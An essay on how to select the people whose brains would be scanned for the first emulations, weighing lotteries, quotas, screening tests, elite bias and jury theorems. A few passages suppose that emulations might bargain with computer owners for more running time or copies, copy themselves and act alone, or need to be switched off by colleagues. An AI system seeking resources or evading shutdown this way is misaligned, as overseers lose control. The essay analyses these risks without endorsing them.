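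Volunteers can cheat as well. If one of the eight graduates in the earlier example hides their degree, their chance of selection rises from 25% to 40%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies how far a selection program can limit such gains. People have little reason to lie to get into a few weekends of meetings about local transport, but a place among the first emulations would be much more tempting.

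### Who says yes

If 3% of the people invited accept, the other 97% have no influence on the panel. Quotas only partly make up for that, because they correct the balance between groups, such as graduates and non-graduates, but don't make the volunteers in each group typical of it.

Suppose half the population trusts public institutions and half doesn't, with the same mix of ages, sexes and education in both halves. If 5% of the trusting half and 1% of the others accept an invitation to join the panel, 83% of the volunteers will be trusting. Quotas for age, sex and education would barely change that figure, so the panel would match the country on those traits but still have far too many people who trust institutions.

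Organisers could add a quota for trust, but only if they thought of the problem, knew how common trust was in the population and got honest answers. The 2020 paper's method estimates how likely each kind of person is to volunteer and gives reluctant kinds a better chance in the draw. This also works only for recorded traits.

### How large a panel must be

Even if nobody refuses to take part, a small panel will probably miss a small group. A random panel of 12 has an 89% chance (0.99 to the power of 12) of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. That chance falls to 37% for a panel of 100 and to under 1% for a panel of 500. One per cent of the world is about 80 million people, more than the population of France. For a group a tenth of that size, a panel of 500 still has a 61% chance of including nobody, and organisers would need about 3,000 members to be 95% sure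 of including at least one.

A quota can guarantee a small group a place on the panel, but someone has to decide which groups get a quota. A single member also can't show how 80 million people disagree with each other.

Chance also affects larger groups. If 45% of people would answer yes to a question and 55% would answer no, the yes side has about a 13% chance of winning a majority in a random panel of 100, and about a 1% chance in a random panel of 500. A 13% risk hardly matters for an advisory body, because somebody else can reject its advice, but it is large for a panel whose first majority decision might be permanent.

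### Two lotteries for the whole world

In 2021 a network of civil-society groups ran the Global Assembly on climate change, the first worldwide citizens' assembly chosen by lot. To choose the planned 100 members, a computer first picked 100 points on the map, with a cap so that the most populous countries didn't get too many. The computer used NASA population data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The organisers then found a local organisation near each point to act as host. Each host had to recruit four to six people living within 200 kilometres, and the pool reached 675. A second lottery took one person per point while meeting quotas for gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

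Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation of the project, list the seats alongside each country's share of the world's population in 2020. The share is also the number of places a country would deserve on a world panel of 100. (India has since overtaken China.)

| Country | Share of world population | Seats drawn |
|---|---|---|
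| China | 18.2% | 18 |
| India | 17.8% | 18 |
| United States | 4.3% | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 4 |
| Brazil | 2.8% | 3 |
| Pakistan | 2.7% | 3 |
| Nigeria | 2.6% | 3 |
| Bangladesh | 2.2% | 2 |
| Russia | 1.8% | 2 |
| Ethiopia | 1.5% | 1 |
| Philippines | 1.4% | 2 |
| Egypt | 1.3% | 1 |
| DR Congo | 1.1% | 2 |
| 36 other countries and territories | 16.8% together | 36 |
| Everywhere else | About 22% together | 0 |

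More than a fifth of the world's people lived in countries with no seat in the assembly. Japan and Mexico, with over 120 million people each, got none, while Singapore got one. This happened by chance rather than by mistake. A country with 1.6% of the world's people has about a 20% chance of getting no seat in a simple random draw of 100 people. The Pacific islands, which rising seas threaten, also had no seat, although the assembly was about climate change.

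The members chosen within the places drawn closely matched the world's population. Half were women, and about a third had never been to school or had left before the age of 12. They spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator. Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' own summary, reports that 99 people took part and 98 stayed to the end of 68 hours of online sessions. The project raised $972,535, or under $10,000 per member, including money spent on side events. The low estimate for mapping a single mouse brain is $100 million, so the cost of a worldwide lottery is no reason to avoid one.

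The weakest step was local recruitment. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, but some members were the hosts' colleagues or friends, and some hosts invited relatives of people they knew. This was understandable, because lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors, stopping strangers in the street was dangerous in some cities, and in authoritarian countries it was hard to approach random people about a political event. But it favoured people with connections to charities and campaign groups. If a panel of templates were recruited this way, a host who could nominate six friends for the draw could instead sell those nominations, which would be extremely valuable.

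Language also gave some members more influence than others. The organisers used English as the common language, so English speakers could follow the experts directly and seemed to dominate discussions. Translators sometimes reduced a long story to one sentence, and one member heard a translator replace a woman's opinion with a different one. Six of the ten people in overall charge were based in Europe, and no independent board handled complaints. Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so hostility to the project probably doesn't explain these criticisms.

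A second global assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), the organisers drew locations in September 2025, giving slightly more weight to regions threatened by climate change, and held 14 three-hour sessions. The 105 members came from more than 60 countries, compared with 49 countries and territories in 2021. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that local hosts again helped with recruitment and translation, so the same weakness may have remained.

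The extra weight for threatened regions means the panel doesn't match the population exactly, and the public may like that. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* (2026) reports that people trust climate assemblies more when those most affected have a bigger say. This is harder to apply to emulation, because a bad outcome might affect everyone.

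### Lottery, election and appointment

Elections favour people who want power and can raise money or already have a famous name. Nobody has held a worldwide election, and voters in one would know almost nothing about most of the candidates. Appointment by governments favours people they find convenient. The United Nations chooses its secretary-general this way. As Feygin and colleagues note, the official criteria are deliberately vague, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so the winner must be someone none of them strongly dislikes. A lottery lets in people who would never have stood for office or come to a government's attention, including the third of the 2021 members who had little or no schooling.

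The three methods are open to different kinds of corruption. Candidates need money before they win, so donors can buy influence early. Governments can trade appointments for favours. Bribing people before a lottery is mostly wasteful because nobody knows who will win, but once drawn, the winners may be poor and easy to find. The 2021 assembly paid each member $600, at least two months' income where people typically earn less than ten dollars a day. A briber with millions could offer a lot more. Scanning members soon after the draw would leave less time for bribery. After scanning, the main danger would be whoever owned the computers, since an emulation might do a great deal in exchange for more running time or another copy of itself.

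Lotteries do worst on accountability. Voters authorise an elected politician to act for them and can later vote that person out. An appointee answers to a government. People chosen by lot have no mandate from anyone and nobody to answer to; the 2021 members officially represented only themselves. This is tolerable in citizens' assemblies because they usually only give advice, and a parliament or the voters decide whether to follow it. Organisers also hold a lot of power over these assemblies. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes how the French prime minister nominated the two co-chairs of the committee that set the agenda for France's climate convention. They appointed 13 others, while the citizens chosen by lot shared two rotating seats.

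Emulation weakens the case for elections if voters can't remove the winners later. The voters would still have authorised the winners once, which has some value, but a referendum on the rules of a lottery could give similar authorisation without favouring ambitious people. It would be odd to call either arrangement accountable unless somebody outside the group could switch it off.

### Looking like the world and thinking like it

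Quotas for age, sex and education aim at descriptive representation, where panel members represent people by resembling them. This assumes that people from similar backgrounds have similar outlooks, which is only partly true. Neighbours of the same age and income can disagree completely about religion, punishment or what makes life worth living.

The Global Assembly even had a quota for opinion. About 32% of its members had answered no when asked whether climate change was a global crisis, matching the world figure. Yet Curato and colleagues found no denial of climate change and no deep criticism of capitalism in the sample of small-group discussions they classified. Most speakers wanted faster and fairer action within the existing economic system. The expert material may have caused some of this, because the advisers focused on what could happen within five years and left out more radical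 ideas. Members also tended to treat the sessions as lessons and the facilitators as teachers, which may have made them less likely to challenge the material.

So a varied membership doesn't guarantee varied arguments, at least when experts frame the discussion. The members may have had different values but kept quiet about them, and an emulation that kept quiet in a meeting could still act on its beliefs later.

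A panel of templates mainly needs to reflect the world's values, since the emulations would act on the values of the people chosen. A panel with the right number of women and farmers could still reflect the world's values badly. Demographic quotas help, though, because they make the panel easier for outsiders to accept and bring in experience, such as having gone hungry, that a values questionnaire would miss.

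Quotas for values would be harder to run than quotas for age. Organisers would have to choose which values to measure, and applicants could lie about their values more easily than about their age, which organisers can check against a birth certificate. Opinions on particular policies are also a poor target because they can change quickly. In the 2026 assembly, support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, according to Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). Deeper values, such as how much someone cares about strangers, presumably change more slowly.

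The organisers could send a short, anonymous questionnaire about values with every invitation, and pay people to return it even if they refuse to take part. Some would ignore it, but the organisers could compare the volunteers with many of those who said no. If the two groups were very different, they could then enlarge the panel or adjust the draw.

### When the job is to be scanned

Members of a citizens' assembly give up some evenings, whereas a person chosen as a template might die in the scan, and the emulation would have no fixed term and perhaps no way to resign. Ancient Athens filled many offices by lot, but it limited the damage a bad choice could do by restricting most offices to a year and examining the holders' conduct afterwards. A panel of permanent emulations would lack these safeguards.

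Consent is also much harder to give. Feygin and colleagues point out that a template who survived might regret the decision but be unable to reverse it, because ethical rules might forbid switching off the emulation. Opponents of artificial life might attack the template. The template would also lose their privacy, which would expose what they knew about other people. Feygin and colleagues therefore suggest extending informed consent to close relatives, so a husband or sister could reasonably object to a scan the volunteer wanted. The emulation would also be bound from the start by an agreement it had not signed.

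All this would shrink the pool. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of people would join an ordinary assembly, and that one in a thousand of those would also accept a fatal scan. Organisers would then have to invite about 33 million people to get 1,000 volunteers for a panel of 100. A worldwide project could probably manage that many invitations.

The bigger problem is that the people who accept would differ from those who refuse. Anyone who thinks a copy of their brain wouldn't be them has little reason to die for it. Many religious people would refuse because they believe in a soul that no scanner can capture, and many parents of young children would refuse because of their children. Quotas could still secure the right number of Muslims, Catholics or parents, but the Muslims and Catholics would have unusual views about death, and the parents would be unusually willing to leave their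 families. Quotas for religion or family size can't correct this bias, which affects the kinds of values the panel needs to represent accurately.

Courts deal with reluctant jurors by making jury service compulsory. Forcing people to undergo a scan that kills them would be indefensible, so the bias would remain as long as scanning is destructive. If scanning were harmless, many of the parents would agree to take part, though probably fewer of the people who object to being copied at all.

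## What screening does to the mix of people

A fatal scan would put off most people before anybody tested them, and the selectors' tests would then exclude more. Both proposals could use such tests, since a project can test people drawn by lot as easily as people who answered an advertisement. The tests are meant to keep out dangerous people, but they also turn away harmless ones. If the harmless people turned away have something in common, the group that remains will have different values from the group that was tested.

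### The arithmetic of a safety test

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and that 2% of them, or 200, would abuse the power. (These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many people would abuse a power that nobody has ever had.) A test catches 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 160 dangerous people and 980 harmless ones, so about six in seven of the 1,140 people it rejects would have done no harm. Of the 8,860 who pass, 40 are dangerous, or 0.45%.

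The selectors could add a second test that works equally well and reject anyone who fails either. The last column of the table assumes the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| | No test | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless applicants rejected, out of 9,800 | 0 | 980 | 1,862 |
| Dangerous applicants who pass, out of 200 | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Chance of a dangerous member in a group of 10 | 18% | 4% | 1% |
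| Chance of a dangerous member in a group of 200 | 98% | 60% | 18% |

One test makes a group of ten fairly safe, but a group of 200 is still more likely than not to include somebody dangerous. To reduce that chance to 4%, a single test would have to catch about 198 of the 200 dangerous applicants. I doubt any interview or questionnaire comes close. Adding a second test helps a lot but means rejecting 19% of all harmless applicants.

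The table is probably too optimistic, because the two tests' mistakes would overlap and dangerous applicants have the most reason to prepare. If preparation meant the first test caught only 40% of dangerous applicants instead of 80%, a group of 200 would have a 93% chance of including a dangerous member, and the test would still reject 980 harmless people.

### When one bad member is enough

A 60% chance is far too high if every emulation can copy itself and act alone. If a disaster takes three dangerous members working together, testing cuts the risk for a group of 200 from about 76% to 6%. If it takes a majority, testing makes almost no difference, because even in an unscreened group of ten, the chance that six or more members are dangerous is about one in 80 million if they applied independently.

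So screening would add very little safety to a project whose members really couldn't act without a majority, but it would still reject just as many harmless people. A project that couldn't enforce majority rule would have a much better reason to screen hard and accept a less representative group.

Majority rule doesn't make a dangerous member completely harmless. That member decides the vote when the others split evenly and, if persuasive, might win over well-meaning members. Requiring unanimity would let any decent member block a proposal, but it would also let a dangerous member veto everything, including a proposal to switch that member off.

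### Picking the best magnifies small gaps

A test that most people pass can't change a group's make-up very much. Suppose one community makes up 20% of the 10,000 applicants, and the safety test is so biased that all 980 of the harmless people it flags belong to that community. The community would still make up 11% of those who pass.

A much milder bias can do more damage when a project picks only the best applicants. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, and the community's average is half a standard deviation below everyone else's. That's a modest gap, since 31% of the community would still beat the average of the others. The community's share of the people chosen depends on how selective the project is.

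| Applicants chosen | Community's share of those chosen |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% |
| Top half | 14% |
| Top 10% | 9% |
| Top 1% | 6% |
| Top 0.01% | 3% |

To get into the top 1%, an applicant must score about 2.3 standard deviations above the larger group's average. About 1.2% of the larger group do, compared with 0.3% of the community. The normal curve falls proportionally faster the further a score is above the average, so each rise in the cutoff excludes a larger share of the lower-scoring community's qualifying members than of the larger group's.

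The gap could come from taking the test in a second language, or from questions written by people who all went to similar universities, rather than from any difference in ability or character. Selectors could correct for this by taking the top 1% of each community separately. That would restore the community's 20% share and lower its cutoff by about 0.4 standard deviations, which seems a small concession. But they can only do this for communities they've thought of, and many outlooks aren't recorded on application forms.

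### Philosophical competence and atheism

In the 2025 discussion, the critic of selecting the early batches of people for philosophical competence said that it either goes with atheism or causes it, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented. The critic was otherwise fairly open to emulating carefully selected people, but worried that power would corrupt them.

A survey of professional philosophers in late 2020 shows roughly how large the effect might be. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. About 67% of those who answered the question about God accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19% accepted or leaned towards theism. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020. A panel of 100 people who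 resembled the philosophers would have about 67 atheists, while a panel that resembled the world would have about 24 people with no religion, including agnostics and people who described themselves as "nothing in particular".

The comparison isn't exact, because the philosophers reported a belief and Pew counted affiliation. Someone can be a Buddhist, or keep Jewish customs, without believing in a god. Some of the difference also comes from where philosophers work, since richer countries tend to be less religious. But philosophers would still look unusual in the United States, where 30% of people have no religion.

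The survey might also mislead selectors about nonreligious people. Pew Research Center estimates that about 1.3 billion of the world's 1.9 billion religiously unaffiliated people live in China. Outside China, about one person in ten has no religion. A panel of philosophers could have far too many atheists and still include hardly anyone from China.

The philosophers differ from most people in more than religion. About 45% thought eating meat was ordinarily wrong, though most people in the world eat it. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. Of the philosophers, 35% thought the person would survive and 40% thought they would die. If the scan were fatal, the philosophers who volunteered would presumably come mostly from the 35%, and they might differ from their colleagues in other ways too.

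So the critic is probably right about the facts, at least if the selectors' idea of competence resembles what academic philosophers do. How much this matters depends on which of the critic's two explanations is correct. If thinking carefully about religion leads people to atheism, many believers would give up their faith after enough reflection, and the atheists on the panel would only have got there sooner. The panel might then be a reasonable guide to people's extrapolated volitions, though believers would be very hard to persuade of this. But if religious students simply avoid philosophy or leave it sooner, the selectors would be excluding most of the world's religious outlooks for no benefit. Atheism is reportedly more common among people who have studied philosophy for longer, but either explanation would produce that pattern.

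The selectors could avoid some of the problem by looking for good reasoners within each tradition. Islamic jurists, rabbis and Buddhist scholars all have long training in argument, and few of them would appear in a survey of English-language philosophy departments. But somebody would have to judge whether a jurist and a logician were equally competent, and no one is obviously neutral.

### Whom the exclusions would remove

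Feygin and colleagues' procedure excludes people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, people with violent convictions and, less directly, people who care a lot about tradition. Feygin and colleagues don't estimate how many people each rule would remove or how much safer it would make the group, so the estimates here are rough guesses and worked examples.

The psychiatric list names five conditions and ends with "etc." Perhaps 5% of adults would meet the criteria for at least one of the five if a psychiatrist examined everybody. But the rule excludes only people who have been diagnosed, and the chance of being diagnosed depends heavily on where someone lives. If doctors had diagnosed 80% of cases in one country and 10% in another, the rule would exclude 4% of adults in the first and 0.5% in the second. In either country, it would admit a charming narcissist who had never seen a reason to visit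 a psychiatrist and exclude somebody who had sought help and recovered.

In their conclusion, Feygin and colleagues use a much broader rule, requiring people "without mental disorders", which seems to cover depression and anxiety as well. In a country where diagnosis is easy, that could remove a quarter of adults or more, and probably more women than men. They also want to exclude anyone whose behaviour deviates significantly from normal, particularly if it does harm. Taken literally, this would rule out some of the exceptionally kind people they hope to find.

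Excluding people with violent convictions would mostly remove men, and disproportionately men who are poor or live in heavily policed areas. It wouldn't change the overall balance much. If 5% of men and 1% of women had such a conviction, the share of women would only go from 50% to 51%. But the group would have no member who had committed a violent crime and changed, and it might later have to decide how to punish people and whether to forgive them. The psychiatric rule has a similar effect, because nobody in the group would know from their own experience what psychosis is like. (Whether it is fair to the people excluded is a separate question.)

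Preferring people who give little weight to tradition would probably change the group most. In the list of values Feygin and colleagues use, tradition means respecting and accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion, as a large part of humanity does. Suppose religious people score half a standard deviation higher on tradition than nonreligious people. If selectors kept the quarter of applicants with the lowest scores, the religious share would fall from 76% to about 64%. If they kept only the lowest 1%, it would fall to about 46%. The true gap in scores might well be larger.

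Even those figures understate the change, because the religious people who passed would be the ones least attached to their religion's customs. As with the bias from a fatal scan, a quota for religion wouldn't fix this. Fewer people from poor countries would pass too, since Pew Research Center finds that countries with low scores for health, education and income tend to have high rates of religious affiliation.

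It's hard to see what the project gains by screening out people who value tradition. Feygin and colleagues want contented people, and they prefer low scores on tradition because earlier research linked high scores to lower life satisfaction. That research found almost no link between life satisfaction and wanting power, but a project has an obvious safety reason to avoid people who want power. It has no comparable reason to avoid people who value tradition. I would keep the filter for power and drop the one for tradition.

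### What elites want

Selectors who pick for competence will mostly get people political scientists would call elites, such as officials, researchers and leaders of organisations. These people might not want the same things as the public, and they might respond to situations differently because they know more.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested both claims in work published in 2022. For the second, he collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on political elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and on ordinary people. The researchers varied something about the situation and measured how much people's answers changed. Kertzer made 162 comparisons of the change in the two groups. Only 39 showed a statistically significant difference, and that fell to 19, or about 12%, after he corrected for the false positives that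 come from making many comparisons.

This evidence that elites make decisions much as everyone else does is weaker than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reviewed each experiment. They removed tests that weren't really political or weren't real treatments, and pooled similar ones, which raised the share of significant differences to 23%. The larger problem was that most of the experiments had hardly affected anybody. Only 28 of the treatments clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 clearly changed the elites'. When neither group reacts to a treatment, their reactions will look alike even if the groups differ. Among the 30 treatments that clearly moved elites, 63% produced a significant difference from the public. That figure probably overstates the gap, because selecting cases where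 one group reacted strongly makes a difference more likely.

Kertzer's evidence on attitudes is more useful here. He compared how 5,741 American foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the public answered the same questions in twelve rounds of surveys from 1975 to 2018. For each round, he calculated the correlation between the two groups' answers across the questions, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The raw correlations ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, they ranged from 0.76 to 0.90.

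Much of the gap therefore comes from who becomes an elite rather than from what they learn on the job. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a post on an economics blog, concludes that elites argue more from their class and background than from their expertise, which makes the expertise less valuable. That goes a bit far, because the correlations show that elites and the public rank issues in a similar order, which could be true even if elites were 20 points more supportive of everything. The surveys were also about foreign policy, where most people have no strong personal stake. Guntermann and Lenz looked at a wider range of topics, using the control group from each experiment, and found a correlation of 0.87 without demographic adjustment.

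This is fairly encouraging for a vetted group, because if most of the gap comes from background, selectors could close much of it by recruiting competent people from more varied backgrounds. But it also means that a group chosen for competence alone will probably bring in the views of a particular class, and its members may well attribute those views to their expertise.

The members might try to correct for this by asking themselves what everybody else would want, but elites don't seem very good at that. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that elites consistently thought the American public was more isolationist than it was. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) describes Alexander Furnas's finding that officials, lobbyists and media figures all assumed the public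 agreed with them more than it did. People who make that mistake have no reason to think they need to consult anyone. An emulated group could at least survey the rest of humanity, as long as other people were still around.

### Fine principles and actual conduct

Selectors who accept a less representative group in exchange for better character need evidence that the people they pick behave better. Research on politicians and ethics professors gives them little reason to be confident of that.

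In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) ran five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local officials and 1,800 members of the public. When he asked about democracy in the abstract, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect the rights of a minority, the politicians gave more democratic answers than the public. He also gave people specific choices about policies that would weaken their opponents, and in three of the experiments he changed only whether the respondent's own party was in the majority. Here, politicians were about as willing as everybody else to entrench their party's power. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in closely fought districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening.

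Bram asked respondents about hypothetical policies, so he didn't observe anyone actually seizing power. Still, a selection panel would usually see candidates in interviews and questionnaires, the setting where his politicians looked best. The local officials also cared less about their own salaries than about fair elections. They would have passed a test for greed, even though they seemed to care more about their side winning the next presidential election than about opposing a ban on their rivals. Many people who would misuse control over emulations might likewise have no interest in enriching themselves and sincerely believe that the other side mustn't win.

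Research on ethicists is more directly relevant to a plan that selects for philosophical competence. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight issues, including voting, vegetarianism, giving to charity, organ and blood donation, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what people had actually done. According to Schwitzgebel's (2011) summary in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, ethicists didn't behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. They didn't reliably live up to their own views either. The link between their beliefs and behaviour was stronger than in the other groups for voting, but weaker for charitable giving.

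In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of all their studies, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behave, on average, no differently from other professors. The studies concern small duties, such as phoning one's mother, and a professor who neglects those might still be completely trustworthy with enormous power. Philosophical skill can also be useful without good character. The 2025 proposer wanted philosophers to catch early mistakes about values, and someone can be good at that without being unusually kind. But selectors would need to test for skill and character separately, and they shouldn't count work on ethics as evidence of good character.

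### Death-qualified juries

American courts have screened jurors for their attitudes for decades, and researchers have measured the effects on the group that remains. In a trial where the defendant could face execution, prosecutors can dismiss any prospective juror who says they would never impose a death sentence, a practice called death qualification. The same jurors usually decide both guilt and punishment, so screening them for their views on punishment also changes who decides guilt.

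A group of studies published in 1984, one of which sampled 811 people eligible for jury service, looked at how much this mattered. *Death Qualification*, an abstract held by the US Justice Department, reports that death qualification would exclude a large group of potential jurors, and that those who remained had different attitudes to crime control and defendants' rights. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth found that it excluded about 15% of white people and 25% of black people, according to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification*.

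Those rates show how a filter can change a group's outlook far more than its demographics. In a jury pool that is 20% black and 80% white, they would reduce the black share only to about 18%. The chance that a random jury of twelve had no black members would rise from about 7% to 9%. But the jury could no longer include anyone who rejected the death penalty outright, and someone who checked only the racial balance might miss that change.

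Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The effects of death qualification on jurors' predisposition to convict*, tested whether this changed verdicts. They divided 288 people into those a court would have allowed to serve and those it would have excluded for refusing to impose the death penalty. Everyone watched the same two-and-a-half-hour video of a simulated murder trial, including the judge's instructions, and then gave an initial verdict. The people eligible to serve were more likely to convict. Nobody's life was at stake, but the result fits the survey, since people who worry less about defendants' rights would presumably need less persuading to convict.

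The screening can also change the people who pass it. Haney (1984), in *Examining Death Qualification*, argued that the questioning influences both the prospective jurors and the lawyers and judges who question them. If a judge spends a long time asking someone whether they could sentence the defendant to death, that person may start to assume that there will be a sentence, and so that the defendant is guilty. Similarly, finalists who spent a year answering questions about how they would govern the world, even modest ones, might come to think that governing it was their job.

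Ardia McCree brought the legal challenge. An Arkansas trial court had removed eight prospective jurors because of their views on the death penalty, and the jury then convicted him of capital felony murder. It rejected the prosecution's request for a death sentence, and he got life without parole. McCree argued that the screening had denied him an impartial jury drawn from a representative cross-section of the community.

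In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against McCree and upheld death qualification. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the research was right and that the practice produced juries somewhat more inclined to convict. But it held that the requirement of a fair cross-section applies to the pool from which a court draws jurors, not to the twelve people who end up on the jury. Even if it did apply to the jury, a violation would require the systematic exclusion of a distinctive group, such as women, black people or Mexican Americans. The Court didn't accept that people who merely shared an attitude that interfered with their duties as jurors were such a group. Justice Marshall dissented, pointing out that the practice excluded at least 11% to 17% of potential jurors who could have judged guilt impartially, and that a disproportionate number of them were black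 people and women.

The majority's view has some merit for juries, but the reasons for it don't apply very well to emulation. Jurors have to apply the law whatever they think of it, a court can't represent every outlook among twelve people, and an appeal court can overturn a verdict. Excluding everyone with a particular outlook defeats the purpose of a representative panel, even if the panel matches the population exactly by race and sex. Under the court's standard, a project could advertise to the whole world, remove everyone who cared about tradition, and still claim to have used a fair cross-section.

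It might do this without meaning to. If members are to restrain each other, the project might reasonably require each to be willing to switch off a colleague who has turned dangerous. That would exclude strict pacifists and people who believe that only God may take a life. The remaining members would be better at policing one another, but they would probably also be harsher on other questions, such as how to punish ordinary people or when to start a war. As the jury research suggests, the project could check for this before scanning anybody by putting such questions to all the candidates and comparing the answers of those who passed with those of the rest.

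## Whether many ordinary people judge better than a few experts

Selectors might accept a group with a narrower range of outlooks if it made fewer mistakes. A few experts will usually judge better than the same number of ordinary people, but a representative panel would be much larger, and individual mistakes can cancel out in a large group.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the basic result in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. There are *n* voters, an odd number so that they can't tie. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

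$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and the bracketed term counts the ways of picking which *k* they are. The theorem states that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and gets as close to 1 as you like.

If five experts are each independently right 80% of the time, the chance that a majority of them is right is 94%. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (20.5%), exactly four are right (41.0%) and all five are right (32.8%).

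| Group | Each member right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 80% | 94% |
| 101 people | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 people | 55% | Over 99% |
| 1,001 people | 51% | 74% |
| 1,001 people | 45% | Under 1% |

About 245 people who are each right 55% of the time would match the five experts, so on these numbers a panel of 100 is too small and a panel of 1,000 is more than enough. But the last two rows show that the result depends heavily on the 55%, and nobody has measured that figure for the sort of question an emulation would face. If common sense misleads people on an unfamiliar technical question, their average accuracy could easily fall below one half, and adding voters would then make the majority less likely to be right.

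Mixing the two groups doesn't always help either. If 96 people who are each right 55% of the time join the five experts and everyone has one vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time, less often than the experts alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), differences in competence are the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better.

### When people make the same mistake

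Real voters don't make their mistakes independently. A secret ballot stops them copying each other, but they may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method at school. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence points to the right answer on four questions out of five. On those questions, each ordinary person is right 60% of the time and each expert 90%. On the rest, it misleads people, and the figures drop to 35% and 40%. The averages are still 55% and 80%, but the groups do much worse than before.

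| Group | Independent mistakes | Misleading evidence on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 94% | 86% |
| 101 ordinary people | 84% | 78% |
| 1,001 ordinary people | Over 99% | 80% |

The large panel now does worse than the experts instead of better. Adding more people wouldn't help, because even a million voters would be right only on the four questions in five where the evidence was good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that accounts for this, in which even an infinitely large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

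Experts can share more mistakes than the table assumes. If all five always agreed, they would be right 80% of the time, no better than any one of them. A vetted team from one small research field might be closer to this case than to five experts judging independently.

### A thousand copies, one opinion

Copies of one template are the extreme case. If the template is right 80% of the time, a thousand copies who see the same evidence will also be right about 80% of the time, because nearly all of them will make the same mistakes.

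Copying can even make a group less reliable. In the earlier example of five independent experts, the majority is right 94% of the time. If one of them makes 1,000 copies and every copy votes, that expert wins every vote, and the group's reliability falls to 80%. Counting each template once would keep it at 94%.

Copies do drift apart, and operators could speed this up by giving each one different evidence or a different field to study. That would remove mistakes caused by what the template happened to read, but it would do little about mistakes caused by temperament, such as overconfidence, which the copies would share whatever they studied.

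### Hong and Page's problem solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give a different reason to prefer a varied group, one that doesn't involve voting. In their simulation, 2,000 positions lie on a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest value. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 4, 12 and 13 who starts at position 100 looks at position 104 and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks 12 positions ahead, then 13, then 4 again, and stops when three looks in a row find nothing better. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the group finishes when no member can improve on the current position.

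There are 6,840 possible solvers (20 × 19 × 18). Hong and Page scored each one working alone, put the ten best in one group and ten random ones in another, and found that the random group did better.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and published the lists from one run. She was attacking Hong and Page, but her lists show how their simulation works. Three of her ten best solvers used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and another two used 4, 12 and 13. A group gets stuck only when none of its steps leads anywhere better, and changing their order then adds nothing. Her ten best solvers had just ten different step lengths between them, while her sample random group had 19 of the possible 20, so the random group could look in nearly twice as many places.

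This advantage depends on the problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when the landscape is rugged (has many separate peaks) and when there are many possible ways to search it.

### The theorem and Thompson's critique

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. It also assumes that whenever the current solution isn't the best, some solver in the pool will change it.

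Thompson's main complaint is that the conclusion follows almost immediately. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. If the die is rolled 50 times, the resulting group of 50 will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. If it is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 results are kept, they will all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. So the random group wins only because it includes every solver, while the "best" group includes just one. She points out that no employer can hire 50 copies of one applicant.

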